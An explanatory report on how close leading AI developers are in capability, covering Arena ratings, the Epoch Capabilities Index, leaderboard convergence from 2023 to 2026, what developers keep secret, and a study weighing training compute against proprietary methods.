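# How close AI developers are to one another, and whether secrecy can keep one of them ahead

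## What a lead is, how it is measured, and what can be kept secret

The most capable AI systems today are large language models, which are programs that developers train on huge amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Training one of the best takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies try. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. The leading companies' best models perform at nearly the same level, although each company hides a good deal from the others. Can this secrecy keep one company or country ahead for long?

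How far ahead a developer is depends on how the lead is measured. The *frontier* is the highest capability that any AI model has shown by a given date, and a developer can be behind it in score or in time. The *score gap* is the difference between two developers' scores on the same date. The *time lag* is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same score. If the developers were runners on a road, the score gap would be the metres between them, and the time lag would be the seconds between the first runner passing a tree and the second passing it.

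### Two scales

The Arena is a public website where visitors put a request to two AI models, compare the answers and vote for the better one. From the votes the site computes a rating for each model, on a scale like that of chess ratings. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one model stands *d* points above another, the share of votes it should win against that model is

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

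A 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the votes, a 100-point lead about 64%, and a 25-point lead about 54%. It takes many votes to distinguish 54% from an even split. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found four companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026.

An Arena rating measures what voters like, which developers can learn, so part of a high rating may come from optimizing for the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues argued in a 2025 analysis, cited by Stanford HAI, that companies able to test several variants of a model privately gain an advantage in the ranking. They also found that training on more Arena-style data raises a model's results on tests derived from the Arena.

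The other common measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored from 0 to 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer separate them. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

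The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, so that a model has a capability and a benchmark has a difficulty in the same units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relation between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

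Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. On WeirdML, a model at ECI 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, the same two models should score 25% and 72%.

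Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the results, rather than setting the difficulties by hand. An easy test from years ago and a hard recent one can share a scale because some models were run on both, or because a chain of other tests with models in common connects them.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150, and all other scores are set relative to these two. Epoch notes that when the index was launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

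These scores are estimates, some based on as few as four benchmarks, and the uncertainty is large enough to matter when the leaders are close. Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026 and can now estimate how likely it is that one model is really better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and more capable than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. A ranking would place Astra above both without showing that the first comparison is much less certain.

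Scores also change after publication, because each new batch of results changes the fit for every model. Lee put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the November newsletter put it at 169. Epoch enters a perfect benchmark result as 99.9%, because its formula cannot handle 100%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on which value replaces 100%.

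A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee computed separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167, so which of the two companies led in September 2026 depended on the field.

### A worked example

On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Users can reach a *closed* model only through its developer's service or licensed partners. Epoch AI compared the two groups in the first months of 2026, and the rows below come from its table. The scores predate the November change of method, which changed the stronger models' scores by only about one point on average.

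| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1–165.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |

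When Kimi K2.6 was released, the leading model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored about 6 points higher. The time lag is measured from the day the frontier passed Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6. GPT-5 fell just short of that score in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November, five months before Kimi K2.6 came out.

If the frontier rose at a steady pace, dividing the gap in points by that pace would give the gap in months. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the frontier gained 9.4 points in eight and a half months, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, a gap of 6 points corresponds to about five and a half months. That is close to the true figure, but only by luck, because the frontier moves in jumps, with weeks or months of no change between them.

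GLM-5.1 shows how much the jumps matter. It scored 149.9, just below GPT-5, which gives it a time lag of eight months. Kimi K2.6 scored less than two points higher and had a lag of five months. The three-month difference is the time between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, when the frontier hardly moved. A follower that clears such a plateau by a fraction of a point shortens its lag by the plateau's full length.

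Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Moonshot's score gap immediately widened from 6.1 to 7.8 points, although its time lag had grown by only three days. GLM-5.1 had also been 7.8 points behind the leader on the day of its release. The same gap therefore corresponded to a lag of eight months in one case and five in the other.

The two measures also diverge when the frontier's speed changes. If a follower stays exactly five months behind, its score gap widens when the leaders speed up and shrinks when they slow down. The score gap can also be known sooner. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues could immediately report that its score of 174 was 5 points above the previous record. Nobody could say how many months that lead would last until a rival scored 174.

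The interval for Kimi K2.6 in the table runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Models can still differ when their intervals overlap like this, because they share much of the error. If Epoch has misjudged a benchmark's difficulty, the scores of every model tested on it shift together. Epoch therefore compared models in pairs. It randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time, and counted how often the open-weight model scored higher than an older closed one.

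The measured lag still depends on what counts as catching up. From January to late May 2026, the average lag was four months when Epoch required the open-weight model to win in at least 5% of the redraws, and six months when it required a strictly higher score. Both figures come from the same data, so a lag quoted without its rule can be off by half. Epoch adds that the true lag may be larger under either rule, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public tests.

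### Five things a developer can hide

What a rival has to do to close a gap depends on what the leader is hiding.

The most complete secret is a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. If the developer does not publish the weights, a rival can get them only by stealing them. The thief gets the model's full capability but not the knowledge of how to build the next one, and the stolen model loses its value as better models appear.

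Training methods are harder than weights to steal, and also harder to guard. They include the model's design, the order of its training material, how the developer rewards good answers, and many small settings found by trial and error. A rival can reinvent them, which takes researchers and computing power for experiments, or hire somebody who already knows them. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads and in their messages to one another, so an intruder who reads those messages could learn something useful without the weights. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *AI #192*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI, that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal chat system, through weaknesses in other firms' software.

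Developers also treat findings about their research as worth hiding. Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed some of the key findings from the published version, including the analysis of what might slow that research down.

Much training data comes from the public web, which is open to everyone. Developers license the rest, commission it from experts or generate it with their own models. A rival that wants similar data must assemble its own, and the quickest way is to hire the people who built the original collection or pay the same kind of experts. People hired from the original developer can also explain which data helped and which was a waste of money, and that knowledge may be more valuable than the files.

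The fourth item on the list is the model's *reasoning text*. Since late 2024 the leading models have written out intermediate steps before they answer, and the developer can show the user only a summary, or only the answer. The full text is valuable to rivals, who can use it for *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. To get it, a rival has to query the model, perhaps millions of times. If the developer hides the steps, the rival must settle for the answers or find a way to get the model to output the steps. A company that sells access to its model cannot fully prevent distillation, because it has to answer its customers' queries.

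The last thing a developer might keep secret is that a capability exists. A rival who merely hears of it doesn't learn how to build it, but does learn that it can be built. A research director who knows that can commit people and money that would otherwise have gone to safer projects. Even a warning can reveal this. In December 2026 three US government bodies pointed to "recent cryptographic and cybersecurity advances", and joined companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI #197*, put off a full account until the facts were clearer. AI's role may prove small, but anyone who read those statements learned that someone had made a discovery.

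### Held, released or in use

A developer can lead by having the best model (released or not), the best released model, or the most widely used model, and a lead in one of these does not guarantee a lead in the others.

Public scores mostly describe released models. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as "unreleased" and gives no score for it. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes on the METR study, concludes that AI companies have internal models more powerful than any available to the public. If so, rankings of released models cannot show how far ahead a company's internal models are, and two companies with similar public scores may have internal models that differ in capability.

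It is not always clear whether a developer has released a model or is still holding it. In autumn 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the top score on a widely cited index, but Mowshowitz complained that the public could not use it at the time. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI had therefore released the model to those customers while holding it back from everyone else.

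Capability is not the only reason people choose a model. Stanford HAI expects cost, speed and reliability to matter more to adoption as the top models become harder to tell apart. In December, for example, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, but he judged it a step back in many kinds of usefulness and kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5.

Secrecy can protect a company's technical lead but weaken its commercial one. Keeping its best model to itself protects the weights and prevents rivals from querying the model. If the company doesn't disclose that the model exists, rivals may not know there is anything to catch up with. But the company earns nothing from outside customers with that model, and leaves them to whoever has released the next best one.

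## The public rankings from 2023 to 2026: a crowded top and a wide spread below

In early 2023 OpenAI's best model had an Arena rating of 1,322 and Google's had 1,117, according to Stanford HAI. A lead of 205 points meant winning about 76% of the votes in a direct comparison. In the survey's 2025 edition, the top four models were about 97 points apart. By March 2026 the best models of eight well-known companies had these ratings:

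| Company | Arena rating | Points behind | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 | 61% |
| Mistral AI | 1,416 | 87 | 62% |
| Meta | 1,335 | 168 | 72% |

Only Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI are within 25 points of one another. Some reports put six companies in this group, probably because Stanford HAI's summary mentions the 25-point cluster and then lists six ratings in the next sentence.

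Stanford HAI also puts the US lead over China at 2.7%. The best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, which gives the American model about 56% of the votes. The 2.7% comes from dividing 39 by 1,464, and that division means little, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the expected votes would stay exactly the same but the lead would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the lead would rise to 8.4%. (Calling 20 °C "twice as hot" as 10 °C is the same mistake.)

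Arena (2026) published a newer ranking on 22 November 2026, with 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Counting only each company's best model, Google led with Gemini 4 Carbon, rated 1,527, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder at 1,512 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,507. These three companies held the top 15 places, and the 15th model was rated 1,493. In Arena's category for software questions, Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point.

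Neither OpenAI nor xAI had a model in the top 15, so the fourth company was at least 34 points behind Google. The gap between the first and fourth companies had been 22 points in March, and 34 in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a copy of the ranking from 5 December 2025. By this measure, the gap between the leading companies narrowed quickly in 2025 and then stopped narrowing.

The leading group's membership has changed more than the spread of scores within it. Meta was last of the eight companies in March, 168 points behind the leader. Eight months later it was second, 15 points behind.

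Lower down, the ratings are even closer together. In an undated edition of Arena's table, the models in places 34 to 43 have ratings between 1,474 and 1,476 and come from seven developers. Most of these ratings have a margin of error of 4 points or more. One Alibaba model in the group, with only 3,896 votes, could belong anywhere from 19th to 63rd place.

The spread is wide only over the full length of the list. In November Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, had a rating of 1,305, so Gemini 4 Carbon would win about 78% of the votes against it. But much of this spread has little to do with which developer is ahead, because the list includes old models, such as the GPT-4 of March 2023, now in 307th place, and models that developers deliberately made small so they would be cheap to run. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini in the same month, and Epoch AI gives Mini a score of 149 on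 the Epoch Capabilities Index, nine or ten points below Pro. A fair comparison of developers has to use each one's best model.

### The whole field has closed up

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) covers the Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The Arena sorts votes by type of request, and the paper uses the eight categories that were available throughout that period, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each category, it measures how far the 10th, 20th and 50th models trailed the leader, and then takes the average.

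Between July 2024 and September 2026 the gap to the 10th model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The lower-ranked models are still behind, but they have closed a larger share of their gap than the 10th model has. This qualifies the usual picture of a tight group of leaders with everybody else far behind.

A gap between ranks can also shrink because one company lists several versions of its model. In the November ranking, eight of the top 15 entries were Anthropic's, including two settings each of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 entering on a single day in July. Raman and colleagues therefore counted developers as well as models. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points grew 1.4-fold.

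Customers have also spread out across developers. Raman and colleagues compared the ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the text. The researchers also calculated an "effective number" of developers, which is four if four developers have equal shares of the traffic and close to one if a single developer has nearly all of it. This number grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. But OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI use, and it sometimes chooses the model for the customer.

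Models with similar overall ratings can have different strengths. Raman and colleagues measured each developer's relative strengths by adjusting for its general level and for each category's general difficulty. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong in following instructions and handling longer requests. Most of these differences did not persist, but in 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter.

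### What chance would produce

A crowded top is surprising because, under a simple model of chance, the highest-ranked AI models should be the furthest apart, even on a list of hundreds.

Suppose that every score is an independent draw from a distribution with an exponential upper tail. This means that however high a score one picks, the models above it exceed it by the same average amount, *s*. Then

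average gap between rank *k* and rank *k* + 1 = *s* / *k*

This is because each of the *k* models above rank *k* + 1 exceeds the model in that rank by *s* on average. The smallest of these *k* margins, which belongs to the model in rank *k*, averages *s*/*k*. The leader's margin over the runner-up should therefore be the largest gap on the list, twice the gap between second and third place and nine times the gap between ninth and tenth.

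The eight companies of March 2026 look quite different. The right-hand column below shows the same total of 168 points distributed according to the formula, which makes *s* about 65.

| Between ranks | Actual gap | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 65 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 and 4 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 and 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 and 6 | 25 | 13 |
| 6 and 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 7 and 8 | 81 | 9 |

The chance of finding the top four within 22 points would be (1 − e^(−22/65))³, or about 2%. But this figure is easy to overinterpret.

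This result depends heavily on Meta. Without Meta, *s* falls to about 36 and the chance rises to 10%. Stanford HAI's selection of eight companies also leaves out the maker of Dola-Seed and other developers that would rank above DeepSeek.

The change over time is stronger evidence. Under the same model of chance, the expected gap from the leader to the 10th model is 2.8 *s*, to the 20th 3.5 *s*, and to the 50th 4.5 *s*. None of these depends on how many models are on the list, so the growing number of models can't explain why the gaps shrank. Under a bell-shaped distribution, going from 100 models to 400 would shrink the gaps at the top by about a tenth, but Raman and colleagues found that they shrank by more than half. So *s* itself must have fallen for the whole field.

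The top 15 entries of November 2026 support the same conclusion. They fit the formula fairly well with *s* at only about 10 points. With that value, the formula puts the tenth entry 30 points behind the leader, and the actual gap was 26. But the entries come from only three companies, so they are hardly independent draws.

The fall in *s* has at least three possible explanations. The measure may have a ceiling above which it doesn't register improvements. Developers may share so many inputs that their results can't differ much. They all use the public web, published research and similar chips, and the leaders have similar amounts of computing power. Or the developers who are behind may improve faster than those who are ahead.

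### Evidence for catch-up

Raman and colleagues tested whether developers improve most where they are weakest. They looked at 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model, and fitted this equation across the eight categories:

Δθ = η + γ + β*g* + ε

Here Δθ is the change in the developer's rating in a category, and *g* is how far the old model was behind the best rival in that category. The term η accounts for the developer's usual change in that category, γ accounts for the usual change in that category in that quarter, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of β was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12, so a deficit 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. If a developer is 40 points behind in mathematics and 10 points behind in creative writing, the equation predicts that its next model will gain about 14 points more in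 mathematics than in creative writing.

Chance could produce the same pattern. If a model's rating is too low by chance, its gap looks too large, and its successor then seems to have improved a lot. To measure this effect, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 comparisons at random into two halves and rated the same models on each half. Chance alone gave a slope of about 0.10, far below 0.48. The relationship also held in 2025 and 2026 separately, and for 10 of the 12 developers.

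A further check suggests that "catch-up" slightly overstates what happened. When Raman and colleagues entered the old model's strength and the best rival's strength as separate variables, the rival's strength had no detectable effect on the new model's strength. Developers improved in their own weak categories whether or not a rival had moved further ahead. Competition may explain this, but the same pattern could appear if a developer sometimes released a model that was poor at mathematics by its own standards and then returned to normal.

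Their theory describes when catch-up would close the gaps completely. In it, each developer decides how much to invest in each capability, and wants the highest possible win rate at the lowest cost. Let **g** be the list of every developer's gap to the leader in every category, and Δ**θ** the list of their improvements in the next period. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- Returns diminish. As a developer's total investment grows, the capability gained from one more unit of investment falls towards zero.
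- Improvements go where the gaps are. For some fixed β > 0, and from some point in time onwards, ⟨**g**, Δ**θ**⟩ ≥ β‖**g**‖².

The left side of the inequality multiplies each gap by the matching improvement and adds up the results, and ‖**g**‖ is the overall size of the gaps. If both assumptions hold, every gap shrinks to zero. The inequality implies that ‖Δ**θ**‖ ≥ β‖**g**‖, so large gaps require large improvements. Diminishing returns make the improvements smaller and smaller, so the gaps must shrink too.

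The inequality carries most of the weight here, so Raman and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee it. More investment must never reduce a capability, every category must count towards the win rate, and each developer must respond optimally to the others in every period. Most importantly, a developer that is behind must still be able to gain from further investment, and the further behind it is, the more it must be able to gain. It then closes at least a fraction β of each gap per period, where

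β = *p*μ / (*M* + *p*μ)

Here μ measures how much a developer can still gain relative to its gap, *p* is the least that an improvement can be worth in competition, and *M* is the upper limit on how fast the cost of extra investment rises. If *p*μ equals *M*, a developer closes at least half of each gap per period. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are demanding. The conditions fail, for example, if a developer is far behind and has almost nothing left to gain from spending more.

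Diminishing returns are also a doubtful assumption while the frontier keeps rising. If the leader gains 10 points with every release and a follower gains points equal to 48% of its gap to the leader, the gap settles at about 21 points, because 48% of 21 is about 10. This kind of catch-up keeps the lead small but doesn't remove it, which fits the actual rankings better than a gap of zero does.

Raman and colleagues warn that their results don't show that public rankings cause developers to converge, because competition and model development change together. The researchers also didn't test the theorem's assumptions directly.

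### Ceilings, selection and tuning

All of these ratings come from the Arena, so the way the Arena works could explain part of the convergence. A rating has no maximum, but voters can reward an improvement only if they notice it. When both models answer an everyday question well, voters may choose between them based on taste.

There are signs that this has happened. Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena in March 2026 with 1,503 points. It had the same rating in November, when the leader had 1,527 points and could expect to win only about 53% of votes against Opus 4.6. Over the same months, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 158 to 174. If the index's original conversion still holds, that is roughly three doublings in the length of task a model can complete. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174, but its Arena rating was 1,502, one point below Opus 4.6.

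The March and November ratings are not strictly comparable, because Arena changed its methods in between. According to Arena, since May 2026 the ratings have included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons, and these chats contain longer and harder requests. Arena also began to correct for two biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company that had answered earlier in the chat. These changes can't explain why Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 are level, because both ratings come from the November list.

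The ceiling is more obvious on benchmarks with a maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. Such tests can now do little to separate the best models. Under Epoch's formula, two models that are 20 and 30 points above the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 should score 98.5% and 99.8%. The same ten-point difference in capability produced a gap of 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI, where one model was above the benchmark's difficulty and the other was below it.

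Faulty questions add to the problem, because even a perfect model can't reliably get them "right". Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, ranging from 2% of the questions in one mathematics test to 42% in another.

Companies that privately test several versions of a model can also choose which result the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this was, using 2 million comparisons from the site, then called Chatbot Arena. It reported that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

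To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four models from other developers between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, whose ratings differed by 38 points. Their simulations are harder to use, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

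The experiment with identical copies allows a rough estimate of how much luck can raise the top score. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high through luck alone. That is nearly the whole distance between the top four companies in March 2026. More votes reduce the margin of error and therefore the effect of luck. With a margin of 4 points, which is common in the 2026 tables, luck would add only about 4 points.

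Selection could crowd the top, since a company can keep testing versions until one matches the leader. But it doesn't explain why the lower ranks moved closer to the leaders. Singh and colleagues found that large companies did most of the private testing and academic laboratories did none, which should have widened the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

Tuning a model to the voters' taste can have a larger effect than luck. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions modelled on the Arena's. Trained without any Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9% but improved little on other tasks. OpenAI and Google, which had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, could do this most easily.

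If many developers tune their models to the same voters' preferences, the models' ratings could converge while their abilities still differ. Other tests should then show wider gaps between the models or rank them in a different order.

### Tests that still separate the leaders

The order of the companies changes. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ten highest scores in Epoch AI's *Models* ranged from 158 to 166, and all ten belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. The highest score had passed 158 in early March, so every other company was at least six months behind, unless Epoch had yet to score its best model. Two months later, Google and Meta were ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic on the Arena. This fits the relative strengths that Raman and colleagues found, since the Epoch index includes much more mathematics and programming than everyday chat does.

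A third index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives another order. It put Astra 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, according to Willison, a programmer who writes a blog about AI. But Epoch considers it almost certain that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1. With leaders this close, the order depends on which tests an index includes and how much each one counts.

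The differences are larger on some individual tests. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7%. Six weeks earlier, ARC Prize had given Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 30%. No ranking based on everyday chat shows such a large gap between the two companies.

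Even this gap depends on how the tester runs the model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. With software that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long sessions, Astra scored 99.9%, at a lower reasoning-effort setting and a lower cost. The change of software raised Astra's score by 37 percentage points, more than the 32 points that separated it from Opus 5.

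## A study of 809 models: secret methods against computing power

The rankings show how close the leading developers are, but not why. A developer can improve its models by using more computing power for training, by adopting methods that the whole field knows, or by finding methods that it keeps secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much each contributes. For 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they compared training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

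### From a regression to multiples of compute

Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation to the 809 models:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(*c*) + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It is zero at a score of 50% and has no upper limit, which suits a test where the last few points are the hardest to gain.

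On the right, *c* is training compute, calculated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress shared across the field. The term ν depends only on the developer and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

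The estimate of β is 0.79. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2, which lifts a score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. The same figure converts a developer's effect into compute. A developer with effect ν does as well as the comparison group would with *M* times as much compute, where

*M* = 10^(ν/β)

The comparison group consists of small developers. For the ten companies that the study treats separately, the formula gives these multiples:

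| Developer | Effect ν | Standard error | Multiple *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |

The paper's claim that some developers are up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others comes from comparing Nvidia with the small developers. Among the ten companies, the widest difference is about 27-fold, between Nvidia and DeepSeek.

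For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors are almost as large as the estimates. OpenAI's multiple could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 550. The study is good evidence that some developers train more efficiently than small ones do, but it doesn't show whether these three leading closed developers are among them. Nvidia's position isn't stable either, since it came last when Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the ten companies' models.

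The developer effect includes better data, better engineers and distillation as well as secrets. The compute figure counts only the new model's own training, so a company that distils from a strong model looks more efficient than it is.

Mertens and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. Over all 809 models, compute explains 32%, the developer 14%, shared progress about 7% and the individual model 47%. The paper's summary gives 14 to 18% for the developer, but this share reaches 34% in one of the samples limited to either the larger or the smaller models of the ten companies. This is partly because models of similar size differ less in compute, so the other factors explain a larger share of the variation.

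The individual model's share is the largest, which fits poorly with the idea of a secret recipe. With the developer and period effects removed, a model at the 90th percentile still gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. A company with a dependable recipe should produce more consistent results. Some of the spread probably comes from models tuned for other purposes, which may do badly on MMLU-Pro, and some from errors in the compute figures. The sample is also less varied than 809 unrelated models would be, because 770 models on the public leaderboard that is the study's main source derive from only 211 base models.

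### Compute at the frontier, methods below it

The equation can also break down the difference between two models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They also compared two small models that both scored just above 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 and the later Minitron 4B from Nvidia. The contributions, in log-odds, were:

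| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, which alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed. The difference between Meta's and OpenAI's developer effects was equivalent to only slightly more than doubling compute. By the paper's estimate, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's (rounded to 80 to 90% in the paper's summary).

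Among the small models, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to offsetting this drop in compute. When small developers' models are included, the compute needed to score 15% fell almost 8,000-fold. Secret methods therefore seem to help most with providing existing capabilities using less compute, and much less with reaching new ones.

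This frontier result explains how the best model improved between 2023 and 2025, but not why one leading company is ahead of another on the same day. If two companies spend similar amounts on training, secret methods could still account for all of the few points between their models.

The result also relies on a guess about GPT-4.5's compute, taken from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates such figures for closed models. When Mertens and colleagues left out the 16 models with estimates from this site, the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, and the growth in frontier compute fell from 5,000-fold to about 80-fold. Compute was still the largest contributor, but it added 1.5 to the log-odds instead of 2.9.

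Results are similar on the mathematics benchmark MATH Level 5, but technique plays a larger role. Compute explains about three-quarters of frontier performance, and the spread between individual models is 186-fold rather than 41-fold.

The more serious limit is that the figure of 80 to 90% describes an earlier generation of models. The study excludes ten reasoning models, among them OpenAI's o1, because they also use a lot of computing power when they answer, which the data don't record. The leading models of 2026 all reason in this way. With the ten models included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although compute remained the main cause.

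### Who gains when training gets cheaper

If better methods mostly make existing capabilities cheaper, they should help followers catch up. But the leader can use them too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe both sides of this with a simple model:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

A developer invests *i* dollars. The function *f*ₕ turns them into computing operations, and *f*ₐ turns the operations into performance *p*. Cheaper chips improve *f*ₕ, and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ.

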